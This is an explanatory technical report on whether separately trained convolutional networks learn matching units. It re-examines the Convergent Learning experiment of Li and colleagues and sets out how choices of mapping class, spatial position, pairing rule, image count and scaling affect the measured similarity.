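# When units in two convolutional networks do not match: different representations, or too simple a mapping?

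## The question and the two explanations

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which detects patterns in the output of the layer before it. The network learns these patterns through training, which starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network labels its training images well. One random number, the seed, determines the starting weights and usually also the order of the training images.

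Two networks with the same design, trained from different seeds, normally reach about the same accuracy, but their units can be hard to match. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one network, with accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They found that many units in one copy had no close counterpart in another, especially in the middle and later layers. They saw two possible reasons. The networks may have learned different things, or they may have learned much the same things and pairing units one to one was too simple a method to show it. Either would produce a poor match, so it takes further tests to tell which is right.

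### What a layer computes, and why the order of its units is arbitrary

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it. These sums form a map, called a channel, of where the filter's pattern appears in the image. The first layer in the networks of Li and colleagues has 96 channels, each with 55 × 55 positions. The fully connected layers near the end of the network have no positions, and each of their neurons computes one weighted sum over all the values in the previous layer. A *unit* is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer.

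The value a unit takes on a given input is its activation. It comes about in two steps, which Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, write as

$$z_\ell = W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = \max(z_\ell, 0).$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, $W_\ell$ contains the weights, and $b_\ell$ adds a constant for each unit. The first step gives the pre-activation $z_\ell$, and the second gives the post-activation $h_\ell$. The function $\max(z,0)$, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), is applied to each unit separately. It keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

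To compare two networks, one shows both the same $M$ images and records the response of every unit in a layer. For a layer of $N$ units, this gives a table $X$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, called the layer's *representation*. Each column holds one unit's responses to all the images. A channel has a value at each of many positions, so one has to decide what goes into its column. Li and colleagues treated positions as further samples, while Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, kept only the value at the centre of each channel.

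The order of the columns is arbitrary. If units 3 and 17 are swapped, along with their incoming weights, constants and outgoing weights, the next layer receives exactly the same sums as before. More generally, reordering the units with a permutation matrix $P$ turns $h_\ell$ into $Ph_\ell$ and the next layer's weights into $W_{\ell+1}P^\top$, and the product does not change because $P^\top P = I$. A layer of 96 units has about $10^{150}$ orderings, all of which compute the same function, and which one a network ends up with depends on the random seed. There is therefore no reason for unit 17 in one network to resemble unit 17 in another, so any fair comparison has to search for matching units first.

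Reordering the units and then applying ReLU gives the same result as applying ReLU and then reordering, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. But a rotation mixes the units, so applying it before ReLU generally gives a different result from applying it after. This is at least some reason to think that single units could be special, and that different networks might learn the same ones.

### The two explanations

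Take a unit in network A whose best-correlated partner in network B has a correlation of only 0.3.

According to the first explanation, non-convergence, network A computes something at this layer that network B does not compute there, and B reaches the same accuracy without it. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two networks can behave alike and still have dissimilar representations. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than behaving alike, since two networks that each classify 59% of images correctly may misclassify different images.

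The second explanation is that network B's layer has the same content in a different arrangement, which the mapping is too simple to detect. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which one network uses six units to cover the range of human faces and the other covers the same range with five. Five of the six units may have reasonably good matches, but the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated unit, even though nothing about faces is missing from the second network.

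Mixing can obscure a match more than a difference in unit counts can. Let $p$ and $q$ be two uncorrelated patterns of equal variance, and let network A have one unit for each. Network B instead has units for $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt{2}$ (these are pre-activations, so negative values are allowed). B keeps all the information, since adding and subtracting its units recovers $p$ and $q$ up to a constant factor. But the correlation between $p$ and either unit of B is only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. If B spreads $p$ evenly over 16 units in this way, the best correlation drops to 0.25, which looks like no match. Something similar can happen in superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has units and each unit carries a mixture of them.

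Both explanations can be true of the same layer, but only one can be true of a given unit, or of a given part of what a unit does. One unmatched unit may have its content spread over a dozen units in the other network, while its neighbour's content is absent there. So the useful question about a layer is how much of the mismatch a better mapping removes, and what remains. The mismatch that remains on held-out inputs (images not used to fit the mapping) is the *residue*. It includes any non-convergence, but also any mismatch caused by the method's shortcomings.

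### The mapping classes

A *mapping class* is the set of functions allowed when predicting one network's activations from the other's. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) bases its measures on the idea that two representations are equivalent exactly when some allowed transformation turns one into the other. Whether two representations count as the same therefore depends on which transformations are allowed.

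Most of the classes in use fit one scheme. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the two representations, and look for the matrix $M$ that makes

$$\lVert X_B - X_A M \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. What differs is the condition on $M$. The table runs roughly from the least freedom to the most, with $x_i$ and $y_j$ for single columns of $X_A$ and $X_B$, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ for the numbers of units.

| Mapping class | Formula | What a perfect fit requires |
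|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching (permutation) | $M_{ij} \in \{0,1\}$; every row and column sums to 1 | Each unit has an identical partner |
| Soft matching | minimise $\sum_{ij} M_{ij} \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert^2$ with $M_{ij} \ge 0$, rows summing to $1/N_A$, columns to $1/N_B$ | The same, but a unit may split its weight among identical partners |
| Rotation or reflection (Procrustes) | $M^\top M = I$ | The images lie at the same distances from one another |
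| Sparse linear | minimise $\lVert X_B - X_A M \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{ij} \lvert M_{ij} \rvert$ | A few units of A suffice to predict each unit of B |
| Linear | any $M$, usually with a ridge penalty $\lambda \lVert M \rVert^2$ | Weighted sums of A's units give B's units |
| Nonlinear | $X_B \approx g(X_A)$, with $g$ for example a small neural network | The function $g$ can work out B's units from A's |

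Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, call one class of maps stricter than another if the first is a proper subset of the second. Permutations are therefore stricter than rotations, rotations are stricter than linear maps, and linear maps are stricter than nonlinear ones. Sparse linear maps fall between permutations and linear maps, but they are neither stricter nor less strict than rotations. A rotation can mix every unit with every other, so it need not be sparse, and a sparse map can stretch the space or use one unit twice, which no rotation does. The case of the six and five face units needs a sparse map.

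Khosla and Williams (2023) designed soft matching for layers of unequal width. In *Soft Matching Distance*, they show that for layers of equal width it gives the same answer as one-to-one matching, apart from a constant factor. Two copies of the same network have equal widths, so soft matching allows no more freedom than one-to-one matching when comparing them. An older alternative is semi-matching, where each unit takes its most correlated counterpart and several units may share one. Semi-matching is easy to compute, but its result depends on the direction of comparison, and it tends to make a wide layer look similar to everything. Khosla and Williams describe two three-unit layers that score 0 against each other, yet each scores a perfect 1 against the same six-unit layer.

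The conclusion a good fit supports depends on how much freedom the mapping has. Kapoor and colleagues read the permutation score as a test of what single units respond to, the Procrustes score as a test of geometry, and the linear score as a test of information content. Two networks can match on one of these tests but not another. For example, many different sets of units can produce the same geometry, so a perfect Procrustes fit does not show whether any single unit in one network recurs in the other.

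Researchers disagree about whether linear maps already allow too much. One argument for allowing them is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear change. If the activations are transformed by a matrix $A$ and the following weights are multiplied by $A^{-1}$, the output is unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accept the algebra but object that training is sensitive to such changes. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and a linear map can shrink a dominant direction to almost nothing or amplify a weak one. Two networks that agree only in their weak directions would then count as no less similar than two that agree in their strong ones. That may be acceptable for testing whether a pattern is present at all, but not for testing whether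 it plays as large a part in both networks.

### What a failed match refutes

A failed match shows only that the two layers are not the same up to the class of mappings used. They may still match under a wider class. Thobani and colleagues found an example of this in copies of an image network trained from different seeds. Linear regression predicted the post-activations of the intermediate layers only moderately well, which raised the possibility that the networks had learned very different representations. But the pre-activations were close to linearly related at every layer, so the mismatch came from the activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU.

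A single good mapping, tested on held-out images, can establish that the original mapping was too simple. Non-convergence is harder to establish because it is the claim that no reasonable mapping exists, and no single failure can prove that. Each failure of a wider class of mappings does make it more likely, provided the fit had enough data and the optimiser worked properly.

If we keep widening the class of mappings, a successful fit eventually stops being evidence that the two representations are the same. For example, if the mapping is allowed to be network B itself, it predicts every unit of B perfectly from the raw image, but nobody would conclude that the pixels and B's last layer are the same representation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that under fairly weak assumptions an unrestricted nonlinear mapping can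 align any network with any algorithm. The paper also reports a perfect score in practice when aligning language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for a simple language task.

Linear maps can also fit anything when there are too few images. Kornblith and colleagues prove that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any measure unaffected by invertible linear changes gives the same result for every representation of full rank. With 4,096 units and 1,000 images, a weighted sum of the units can generally reproduce any column of numbers exactly, including random noise. Testing on held-out images reveals this kind of fit but not the pixel problem, because network B works just as well on new images as on old ones.

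A more flexible mapping reveals more of what two networks share, but it also reveals more similarity where one would expect less, well before it is flexible enough to fit anything. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models and asked which measures could tell models of one family from models of another. Measures that respect geometry or single units separated the families more reliably than linear prediction did.

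Convergence is therefore always relative to a mapping class and to a set of inputs. When Kapoor and colleagues switched to images unlike those in training, early layers of separately trained networks stayed closely aligned, while deeper layers became less aligned in proportion to the shift. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four studies that had reached conflicting conclusions about whether large vision and language models converge, and traces the conflict to criteria of different strength and to different test conditions. Even the number of inputs can matter. One of the criteria is whether two models give an image the same nearest neighbours. If the number of neighbours stays fixed while the test set grows, the neighbours lie closer to the image and the test becomes finer, so agreement can fall although neither model has changed.

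### Why it matters for interpretability

Suppose an interpretability researcher finds a unit that responds to dog faces and wants to know whether a retrained copy of the network has one too. If the two networks' layers match one to one, the copy has a corresponding unit. If they match only up to a linear map, the counterpart is a weighted combination of the copy's units, and a researcher who inspects those units one at a time may well miss it. If the layers did not converge on this pattern, the copy has no counterpart, and the result holds only for the first network.

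The same worry has carried over to language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, separates weak universality, where networks share algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, where the representations themselves converge. The survey considers the strong form less well supported. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who trains a model on data about a disease, finds a mechanism in the model, and takes it as an explanation of the disease. Without retraining from other random seeds, the researcher cannot know whether the mechanism reflects the disease or the seed.

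## The 2015 experiment that raised the question

Li and colleagues first presented their results at a workshop in December 2015. They had lined up the units of two networks by matching and by clustering. For the version published at ICLR in 2016, they added a fitted linear mapping to test whether one-to-one matching was too simple. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), a recent paper on comparing separately trained networks, credits Li and colleagues as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to ask directly whether such networks learn the same representations.

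### The networks and the correlations

The four networks, Net1 to Net4, follow AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8). The original AlexNet was split across two graphics cards, so some layers received input from only half of the channels in the previous layer. Li and colleagues removed the split because it imposes a grouping on the units, and they wanted to see only the groups that training produces. They trained the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks' top predictions were correct for 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the validation images, close to the 59.3% reported for the original.

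They then ran the whole validation set through the networks and correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. For unit $i$ of Net1, with activation $x_i$, and unit $j$ of Net2, with activation $y_j$, the correlation is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\mu_i)(y_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. The average runs over all images and, in the convolutional layers, over all positions, so a conv1 channel contributes 3,025 values per image.

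Correlation ignores the overall strength of a unit's responses, which is useful because that strength differs a good deal between networks. In Net1, the most active conv2 unit that responds to horizontal lines has a mean activation of 121.8, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 average about 27. These units could still be perfectly correlated.

### Pairing the units

Li and colleagues paired the units of Net1 and Net2 both by semi-matching, which lets units share a partner, and by one-to-one matching, for which they chose the pairing with the largest sum of correlations. The table combines the paper's shares of unmatched units with the averages printed in their published code.

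| Layer | Units | No partner above 0.5 | Mean correlation, semi-matching | Mean correlation, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.703 | 0.663 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.556 | 0.507 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.478 | 0.446 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.369 | 0.342 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.416 | 0.385 |

A correlation threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because at that level one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance ($0.5^2 = 0.25$). Even so, about 350 of the 384 units in conv4 fall below it. These figures come from a single pair of networks, but the four networks had nearly the same accuracy, and there is no obvious reason to think this pair is unusual.

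The paper's text describes conv1 and conv5 as the best-matched layers, with a dip between them. This doesn't quite fit the reported numbers, since conv5 does worse than conv2 and conv3 in every column. The match worsens through conv4, then improves slightly at conv5.

Li and colleagues relate the difficulty of matching middle layers to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers and Yoshua Bengio. Its experiments kept the lower layers of a trained network fixed and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy dropped when the split between fixed and retrained layers was in the middle of the network, apparently because neighbouring layers had developed features that depended on one another and the upper layers could not relearn their part alone. If each training run produces its own interdependent set of features,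 the middle layers would be hard to match. This explanation is a guess, and the matching experiment did not test it.

Li and colleagues also looked at the image patches that activated each unit most. The best-matched pairs looked nearly identical, and in conv1 their correlations were close to 1. In the worst-matched pairs, with correlations near 0.3, the Net2 unit looked little like its Net1 partner.

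#### Six units against five

For some units, the one-to-one partner was a much worse match than the semi-matching partner. Li and colleagues suspected that this happened because the two networks used different numbers of units to span the same subspace, as in their example of six face units in one network and five in the other. Every unit in either set is then a weighted sum of units in the other.

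They found real cases of this kind by clustering the units. They linked any two units, from the same network or different ones, whose correlation exceeded a threshold, and then split the resulting graph into groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. In one group, four units from Net1 and three from Net2 all responded to green objects.

Some of the mismatch could arise because the two networks have different numbers of units for the same feature, such as six face units in one and five in the other. If the sixth unit nearly duplicates one of the other five, semi-matching solves the problem by letting the two share a partner. But sharing raises the average correlation in conv4 only from 0.342 to 0.369, so duplicates explain very little of the mismatch. The sixth unit could also be a blend of several others, in which case no single partner would match it and the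 mapping would have to add units together.

The clustering also produced groups with units from only one of the two networks. These groups do not necessarily show that the networks learned different representations, because the clustering starts from the same unit-to-unit correlations as the matching. If Net2 spread the content of a Net1 group thinly over many units, all the correlations might fall below the threshold, and the group would contain only Net1 units.

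#### The check with mutual information

Correlation measures only how well a straight line relates two units. To see whether this was hiding partners, Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much one learns about one unit's value $b$ from the other's value $a$:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

They estimated the probabilities from 60,000 random samples. They sorted each unit's values into bins that each held 5% of the values, plus a separate bin for the many values that ReLU sets to zero. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 stayed the same, and they concluded that correlation was good enough.

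The published comparison covers only conv1 and conv2, where most units already had a reasonable partner, so it doesn't show whether mutual information would have found partners for the 92% of conv4 units that lacked one. Mutual information also still compares one unit with one unit, so it does little to detect content that the other network spreads over a dozen units.

### Letting several units predict one

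Next, Li and colleagues dropped the restriction to pairs. For each convolutional layer, they trained a *mapping layer*, a 1 × 1 convolution that predicts each unit of Net2 as a weighted sum of Net1's units at the same position in the image. The weights form a square matrix, 96 by 96 for conv1 and 384 by 384 for conv4.

Training the mapping layer minimised the squared prediction error plus an L1 penalty, which is a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty pushes a weight towards zero if it does little to reduce the error. Without the penalty, the mapping can be dense, with every unit of Net1 contributing to every prediction. As the constant grows, fewer units contribute to each prediction, and the mapping comes closer to one-to-one.

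Both the inputs and the targets were post-activations, and fitting after ReLU can itself make a linear match worse. Li and colleagues rescaled every channel to have mean zero and the same standard deviation, since otherwise the most active channels would have dominated the fit. They trained the weights by stochastic gradient descent, which improves them in small steps on one batch of examples at a time, and recorded the loss after 4,500 steps:

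| Penalty | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.170 | 0.372 | 0.434 | 0.478 | 0.484 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.169 | 0.368 | 0.427 | 0.470 | 0.478 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.162 | 0.337 | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.172 | 0.392 | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.436 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.484 | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
| $10^{-1}$ | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.477 |

In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of $10^{-3}$ set most of the weights to zero and left the loss close to that of the dense mapping. For conv1, the paper uses a slightly stronger penalty, $10^{-2.6}$, which left an average of 4.7 Net1 units to predict each Net2 unit, at a loss of 0.235. For conv2, the penalty of $10^{-3}$ left an average of 2.5. These averages may overstate how many units contribute meaningfully to each prediction. For example, the paper highlights one conv1 unit that is predicted from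 three Net1 units, with weights of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.008.

Li and colleagues took this as evidence of a mixed code, in which some units recur individually in the other network and others correspond to small groups of units. For example, when they clustered the conv1 units by their mapping weights, they found sets of four units in each network that appeared to span the same four-dimensional space.

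They left out of the further analysis conv3, conv4 and conv5, where the mapping did poorly even without a penalty, "for reasons we do not yet fully understand". They said the representations might be unique to each network, or the training might have found a poor mapping. The test therefore did not answer the question for these layers, where the mismatch was worst. For future work, they suggested trying different training settings and mappings with several hidden layers.

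### Converting the losses into variance explained

A loss of 0.478 for conv4 is hard to judge without knowing the loss of a useless mapping. Li and colleagues do not give that number, but one can estimate it from what they published. The estimate and conclusions below are this report's own inferences from their figures.

Under the heaviest penalty, the losses in all five layers end up near 0.5. A penalty that strong should drive nearly all weights to zero, so 0.5 is probably the loss of a mapping that predicts zero everywhere. Their scaling of the data fits this explanation. They gave each of the $N$ values in a layer's representation a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the average squared length of the target is $N \times 1/N = 1$. They trained the mappings in Caffe, a software library whose standard squared-error loss includes a factor of one half. If they used that loss, predicting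 zero everywhere gives a loss of exactly $\tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$.

The share of variance that a mapping with loss $L$ explains is then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{L}{0.5}.$$

For comparison, if a unit has correlation $r$ with its one-to-one partner, that partner alone, multiplied by the right constant, explains a share $r^2$ of the unit's variance. The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so squaring a mean correlation from the matching gives a lower limit on the average share of variance that single partners can explain.

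| Layer | Dense mapping | Best penalised mapping | One partner per unit, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 66% | 68% | 44% |
| conv2 | 26% | 33% | 26% |
| conv3 | 13% | 23% | 20% |
| conv4 | 4% | 15% | 12% |
| conv5 | 3% | 13% | 15% |

The dense column can't accurately measure what linear mappings can do. A dense mapping can copy the one-to-one pairing by giving each unit's partner the right weight and every other unit a weight of zero, so the best dense mapping must explain at least as much as the pairing. But in conv4, the dense mapping that Li and colleagues trained explains about a third as much as the pairing, and in conv5 even the best penalised mapping explains slightly less.

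These percentages are rough. The losses under the heaviest penalty range from 0.477 in conv5 to 0.517 in conv1, so the zero point may differ a little between layers. Using each layer's own value instead of 0.5 lowers the dense result for conv4 from 4% to 2% and puts the conv5 result below zero, which would make that mapping worse than no prediction.

#### Unfinished training or overfitting

Another sign of a problem in the original table is that a penalty of $10^{-4}$ lowers the loss in every layer, from 0.478 to 0.423 in conv4. A penalty restricts the weights, so it cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data. Either the training had not reached the best fit after 4,500 steps, or the dense mapping had overfitted (learned patterns specific to its training examples) and the table reports its loss on other images.

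Which of these it was depends partly on whether the losses come from held-out images, which the paper doesn't specify and the code leaves unclear. The code reads two series of losses from a log file, labelled "train" and "val" (short for validation). The 0.235 for conv1 is the last value in the "val" series, but the code prints it as "training loss". In the sample log lines in a code comment, the two values are identical to the last digit, which would be unlikely if they came from different images.

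Unfinished training seems a more likely explanation than overfitting. In conv4, each prediction has only 384 weights and each image supplies 169 positions, so a few hundred images provide tens of thousands of examples. Neighbouring positions are similar, so they count for less than independent examples, but overfitting still seems unlikely to remove most of the fit.

Unfinished training could produce this pattern. In the sample log, the loss at step 0 is 1.016, about what random weights would give if the predictions were about as large as the targets and unrelated to them. The missed target would contribute 0.5 and the wrong prediction another 0.5. Training has to remove the error from the wrong prediction, and with hundreds of weights per unit, some of it may remain after 4,500 steps. The L1 penalty shrinks useless weights even when fitting the data does not, which would explain why a small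 penalty helped in every case.

Gradient descent wasn't necessary for the dense mapping. Fitting the mapping is a linear least squares problem, which has an exact solution, and according to Caffe's documentation, gradient descent is not the best way to solve such problems. Let $C$ be the matrix of correlations among Net1's units, and $c_j$ the column of their correlations with unit $j$ of Net2. The best weights for rescaled units are $C^{-1}c_j$ (provided $C$ has an inverse), and they explain a share $c_j^\top C^{-1} c_j$ of unit $j$'s variance. Li and colleagues had already computed both sets of correlations for the matching.

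The re-reading also weakens the result for conv2, where the sparse mapping uses 2.5 units per prediction and has a loss of 0.392, so it explains about 22% of the variance. The dense mapping explains 26%, which is no better than single partners, so nearly matching this poor fit isn't much evidence that a few units are enough. The evidence is better for conv1, where 4.7 units per prediction explain about 53% of the variance, more than the 44% guaranteed by single partners.

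### What the experiment settled

The experiment shows convergence in conv1, where 83% of Net1's units have a partner with a correlation above 0.5 and a linear mapping explains about two thirds of the variance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which reviews evidence that separately trained networks resemble each other, cites the experiment as evidence that the resemblance can extend to individual neurons. The experiment supports this for conv1 and for the best-matched units in later layers, but it would be a misleading description of conv4 as a whole.

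For conv4, the matching showed that few units have a close counterpart in a single unit of the other network. In their introduction, Li and colleagues made the stronger claim that one network learns some rare features that another does not. Their evidence doesn't support this, and in a figure caption they qualify the claim by saying that the features are missing at least from any single neuron. Showing that the features were absent altogether would first require a good mapping from many units to one, which later researchers obtained with better linear fits. Li and colleagues also proposed removing the poorly matched units to see how much accuracy drops. That would show whether a network relies on those units, but not whether the other network has the same content in another form.

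Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, returned to the question with a more formal method. John Hopcroft worked on both papers. The method looks for a set of units $X$ in one network and a set $Y$ in the other that can predict each other. Every unit $x$ in $X$, with its activations over all inputs written as a vector $z_x$, must satisfy

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_x,\ \mathrm{span}(z_Y)\big) \le \epsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert,$$

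which means that some weighted sum of the units in $Y$ comes within a fraction $\epsilon$ of it, and the same must hold in the other direction. To find the largest such pair of sets, the algorithm starts with all the units of both layers and keeps removing any that fail. The similarity of the two layers is the share of units left at the end.

Wang and colleagues applied this to several VGG and ResNet networks, all deeper than AlexNet, and found very low similarity in most convolutional layers, with almost zero similarity in deep networks. Layers near the input and the output sometimes scored higher, which they attributed to the networks having the same input images and target labels.

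Their criterion is strict, however. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a weighted sum has to account for 75% of a unit's squared length, so a unit that is 70% predictable fails. The algorithm then removes that unit and can no longer use it to predict units in the other network, so some of those may fail too. A layer could therefore score near zero even though a linear mapping predicted a good part of most of its units. Wang and colleagues ended by asking whether their networks had learned completely different representations or whether subspace matching was a poor way to measure similarity.

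## Checking that the measurement did not create the mismatch

In conv4, the dense mapping that Li and colleagues trained explained less variance than single partners did, which a properly fitted linear mapping cannot do. So a poor score can come from the measurement and not from the networks, and so can a good one. Before fitting any mapping, a researcher has already decided which positions of each channel to use, how to pair the units, how many images to show and how to scale the activations. Each decision can hide a real match or produce a false one. (So can the choice between pre- and post-activations, as Thobani and colleagues found.)

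### Which positions to compare

A 1 × 1 mapping combines only values at the same position. Suppose a unit in network B detects the same pattern as a unit in network A, but its map is shifted one position to the left. This may not affect B's output, because the next layer's filters can shift by one position to compensate. The correlation between the two units, however, equals the correlation between horizontally adjacent values in A's map. If that is 0.6, an exact but shifted copy scores only 0.6. The shift lowers the score slightly for smooth maps, but can reduce it almost to zero for maps of fine detail.

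Williams and colleagues looked for such displacements in a pair of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. At three layers, they tried every horizontal and vertical shift of one network's maps against the other's to find the best alignment. The best shift was typically close to zero. This is reassuring, but they tested only one pair of networks and shifted all the channels in a layer together. If some units' maps are displaced slightly to the left and others slightly to the right, no single shift aligns them all, and the best one may still be zero.

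Kapoor and colleagues relied on this result when they kept only the centre value of each channel, and they acknowledge that their method may understate alignment where features are slightly shifted. One can check for this by correlating each pair of units at every displacement of up to two positions along each axis (25 correlations instead of one) and keeping the highest. Another option is a 3 × 3 mapping, which can use neighbouring positions but has nine times as many weights to fit as a 1 × 1 mapping. Neither fully corrects for shifts in the first layer of AlexNet, where neighbouring positions are four pixels apart, so a shift of one or two pixels falls between them.

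Averaging each channel over all its positions removes the problem, but it can produce false matches. For example, one unit might detect edges going from dark to light, and another edges going from light to dark. A pale bar on a dark background has one edge of each kind, so over many pictures of bars the two averages rise and fall together, although the units never respond in the same place.

One can also flatten the layer, counting every position of every channel as a separate unit, so that a rotation can mix positions as well as channels. Williams and colleagues show with stacked images of digits that, under such a measure, pictures with scrambled pixels are equivalent to the originals if every picture is scrambled the same way. They prefer to treat positions as extra samples, as Li and colleagues did, which keeps the spatial pattern and applies the same mapping at every position.

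### How to pair the units

Suppose network A has two units for dog faces, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and one for wheels, $a_3$. Network B has one unit for each, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The correlations are:

| | $b_1$ (dog face) | $b_2$ (wheel) |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (dog face) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $a_2$ (dog face) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $a_3$ (wheel) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Semi-matching pairs both of A's dog units with the same unit in B, and its score doesn't show that A has a duplicate. One-to-one matching must leave $a_2$ without a partner. Scoring $a_2$ as zero makes B look as if it lacks something, while ignoring $a_2$ hides the duplicate again.

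Soft matching gives every unit of A a weight of $1/N_A$ to distribute and every unit of B room for exactly $1/N_B$. With $c_{ij}$ for the correlations and $P_{ij}$ for the weight that unit $i$ of A gives to unit $j$ of B, the score is

$$s = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, c_{ij}.$$

For units scaled to mean zero and length one, the squared distance is $2 - 2c_{ij}$, so the $P$ that maximises this score also minimises the soft matching distance. Khosla and Williams compare the problem to shipping goods between warehouses as cheaply as possible. Each unit of A sends a weight of 1/3, and each unit of B receives 1/2. The best plan sends all of $a_1$ to $b_1$ and all of $a_3$ to $b_2$. Each unit of B then has room for 1/6 more, so $a_2$ has to split its weight evenly between the dog unit and the wheel unit.

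| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-matching, from A to B | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 | 0.87 |
| One-to-one, $a_2$ counted as zero | (0.9 + 0 + 0.9) / 3 | 0.60 |
| One-to-one, $a_2$ ignored | (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 | 0.90 |
| Soft matching | 0.9/3 + 0.8/6 + 0.2/6 + 0.9/3 | 0.77 |

The soft score is lower than the semi-matching score because A devotes two thirds of its units to dogs and B only half. If A had two exact copies of every unit in B, the proportions would agree and the soft score would be 1. Soft matching gives 0.5 in the example where two unrelated three-unit layers each score 1 against the same six-unit layer under semi-matching.

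Soft matching doesn't help with retrained copies of one network, though, because their layers have equal widths. If B had a third unit that duplicated $b_2$, soft matching and one-to-one matching would both pair $a_2$ with a wheel unit and score (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.67, even though each network has everything the other has. Semi-matching would still give 0.87. When widths are equal, it is worth computing both the one-to-one and semi-matching scores, because a large gap between them suggests that the networks have duplicated different units.

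### How many images to show

A linear fit can reproduce even random noise when there are no more images than units, and adding images weakens this effect only gradually. If a unit of B is unrelated to the $N$ units of A, a least squares fit to $M$ images still explains on average $N/(M-1)$ of its variance. With 384 units, as in conv4, that is 38% for 1,000 images and about 4% for 10,000.

The usual remedy is to score the mapping on held-out images. Five-fold cross-validation divides the images into five parts, fits the mapping on four and scores it on the fifth, repeating until each part has served as the test. Wu and colleagues score soft matching, Procrustes and linear fits this way. Matching needs held-out images too, because choosing the best of many candidates picks up chance correlations. With 100 images, a unit's best match among 384 unrelated units has a correlation of about 0.3 by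 chance. If the samples are positions within images, all positions from one image have to go in the same part, because neighbouring positions are so similar that splitting them across parts would keep the test from being independent of the fit.

Held-out scoring removes the false match but can leave a false mismatch. A mapping fitted to few images has noisy weights, and the noise makes its predictions worse on new ones. If the best possible linear mapping explains a share $R^2$ of a unit's variance, an unpenalised fit can expect to explain roughly

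$$1 - (1 - R^2)\left(1 + \frac{N}{M - N - 1}\right)$$

on held-out images (the formula assumes normally distributed activations, so it is only a guide). For $R^2 = 0.5$ and 384 units, this comes to 0.19 with 1,000 images and 0.48 with 10,000. A researcher with 1,000 images could easily take the first number for non-convergence.

A ridge penalty reduces the noise by shrinking the weights towards zero, but if it is too strong it also pulls the predictions towards the mean. Its strength therefore has to be chosen on a third set of images, separate from those used for fitting and final scoring. When Khosla and Williams predicted brain responses from network activations, they used 70% of the images for fitting, 10% for choosing among eight penalties between $10^{-4}$ and $10^4$, and 20% for scoring. If the strongest or weakest penalty performs best, the range was probably too narrow.

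More flexible mappings need more images. Williams and colleagues found that their estimate of the distance between two networks took more images to stabilize for linear maps than for stricter ones. The flattened measure needed even more. Its estimated distance was still rising with all 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, so any smaller set would have made the networks look too similar.

### Silent units and scaling

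A unit that never fires on the test images has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation is undefined. Code that replaces the undefined value with zero counts the unit as a mismatch, while a distance-based matching may pair two silent units as identical. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, had this problem with sparse autoencoders, many of whose features are rarely active. They deleted every feature that was silent throughout any one of their five test folds. This is sensible for computing a correlation, but it tends to delete rare features, which are the ones Li and colleagues suspected of appearing in only one network. To test that suspicion, it is better to add images until the rare features fire, and to report how many units remain silent.

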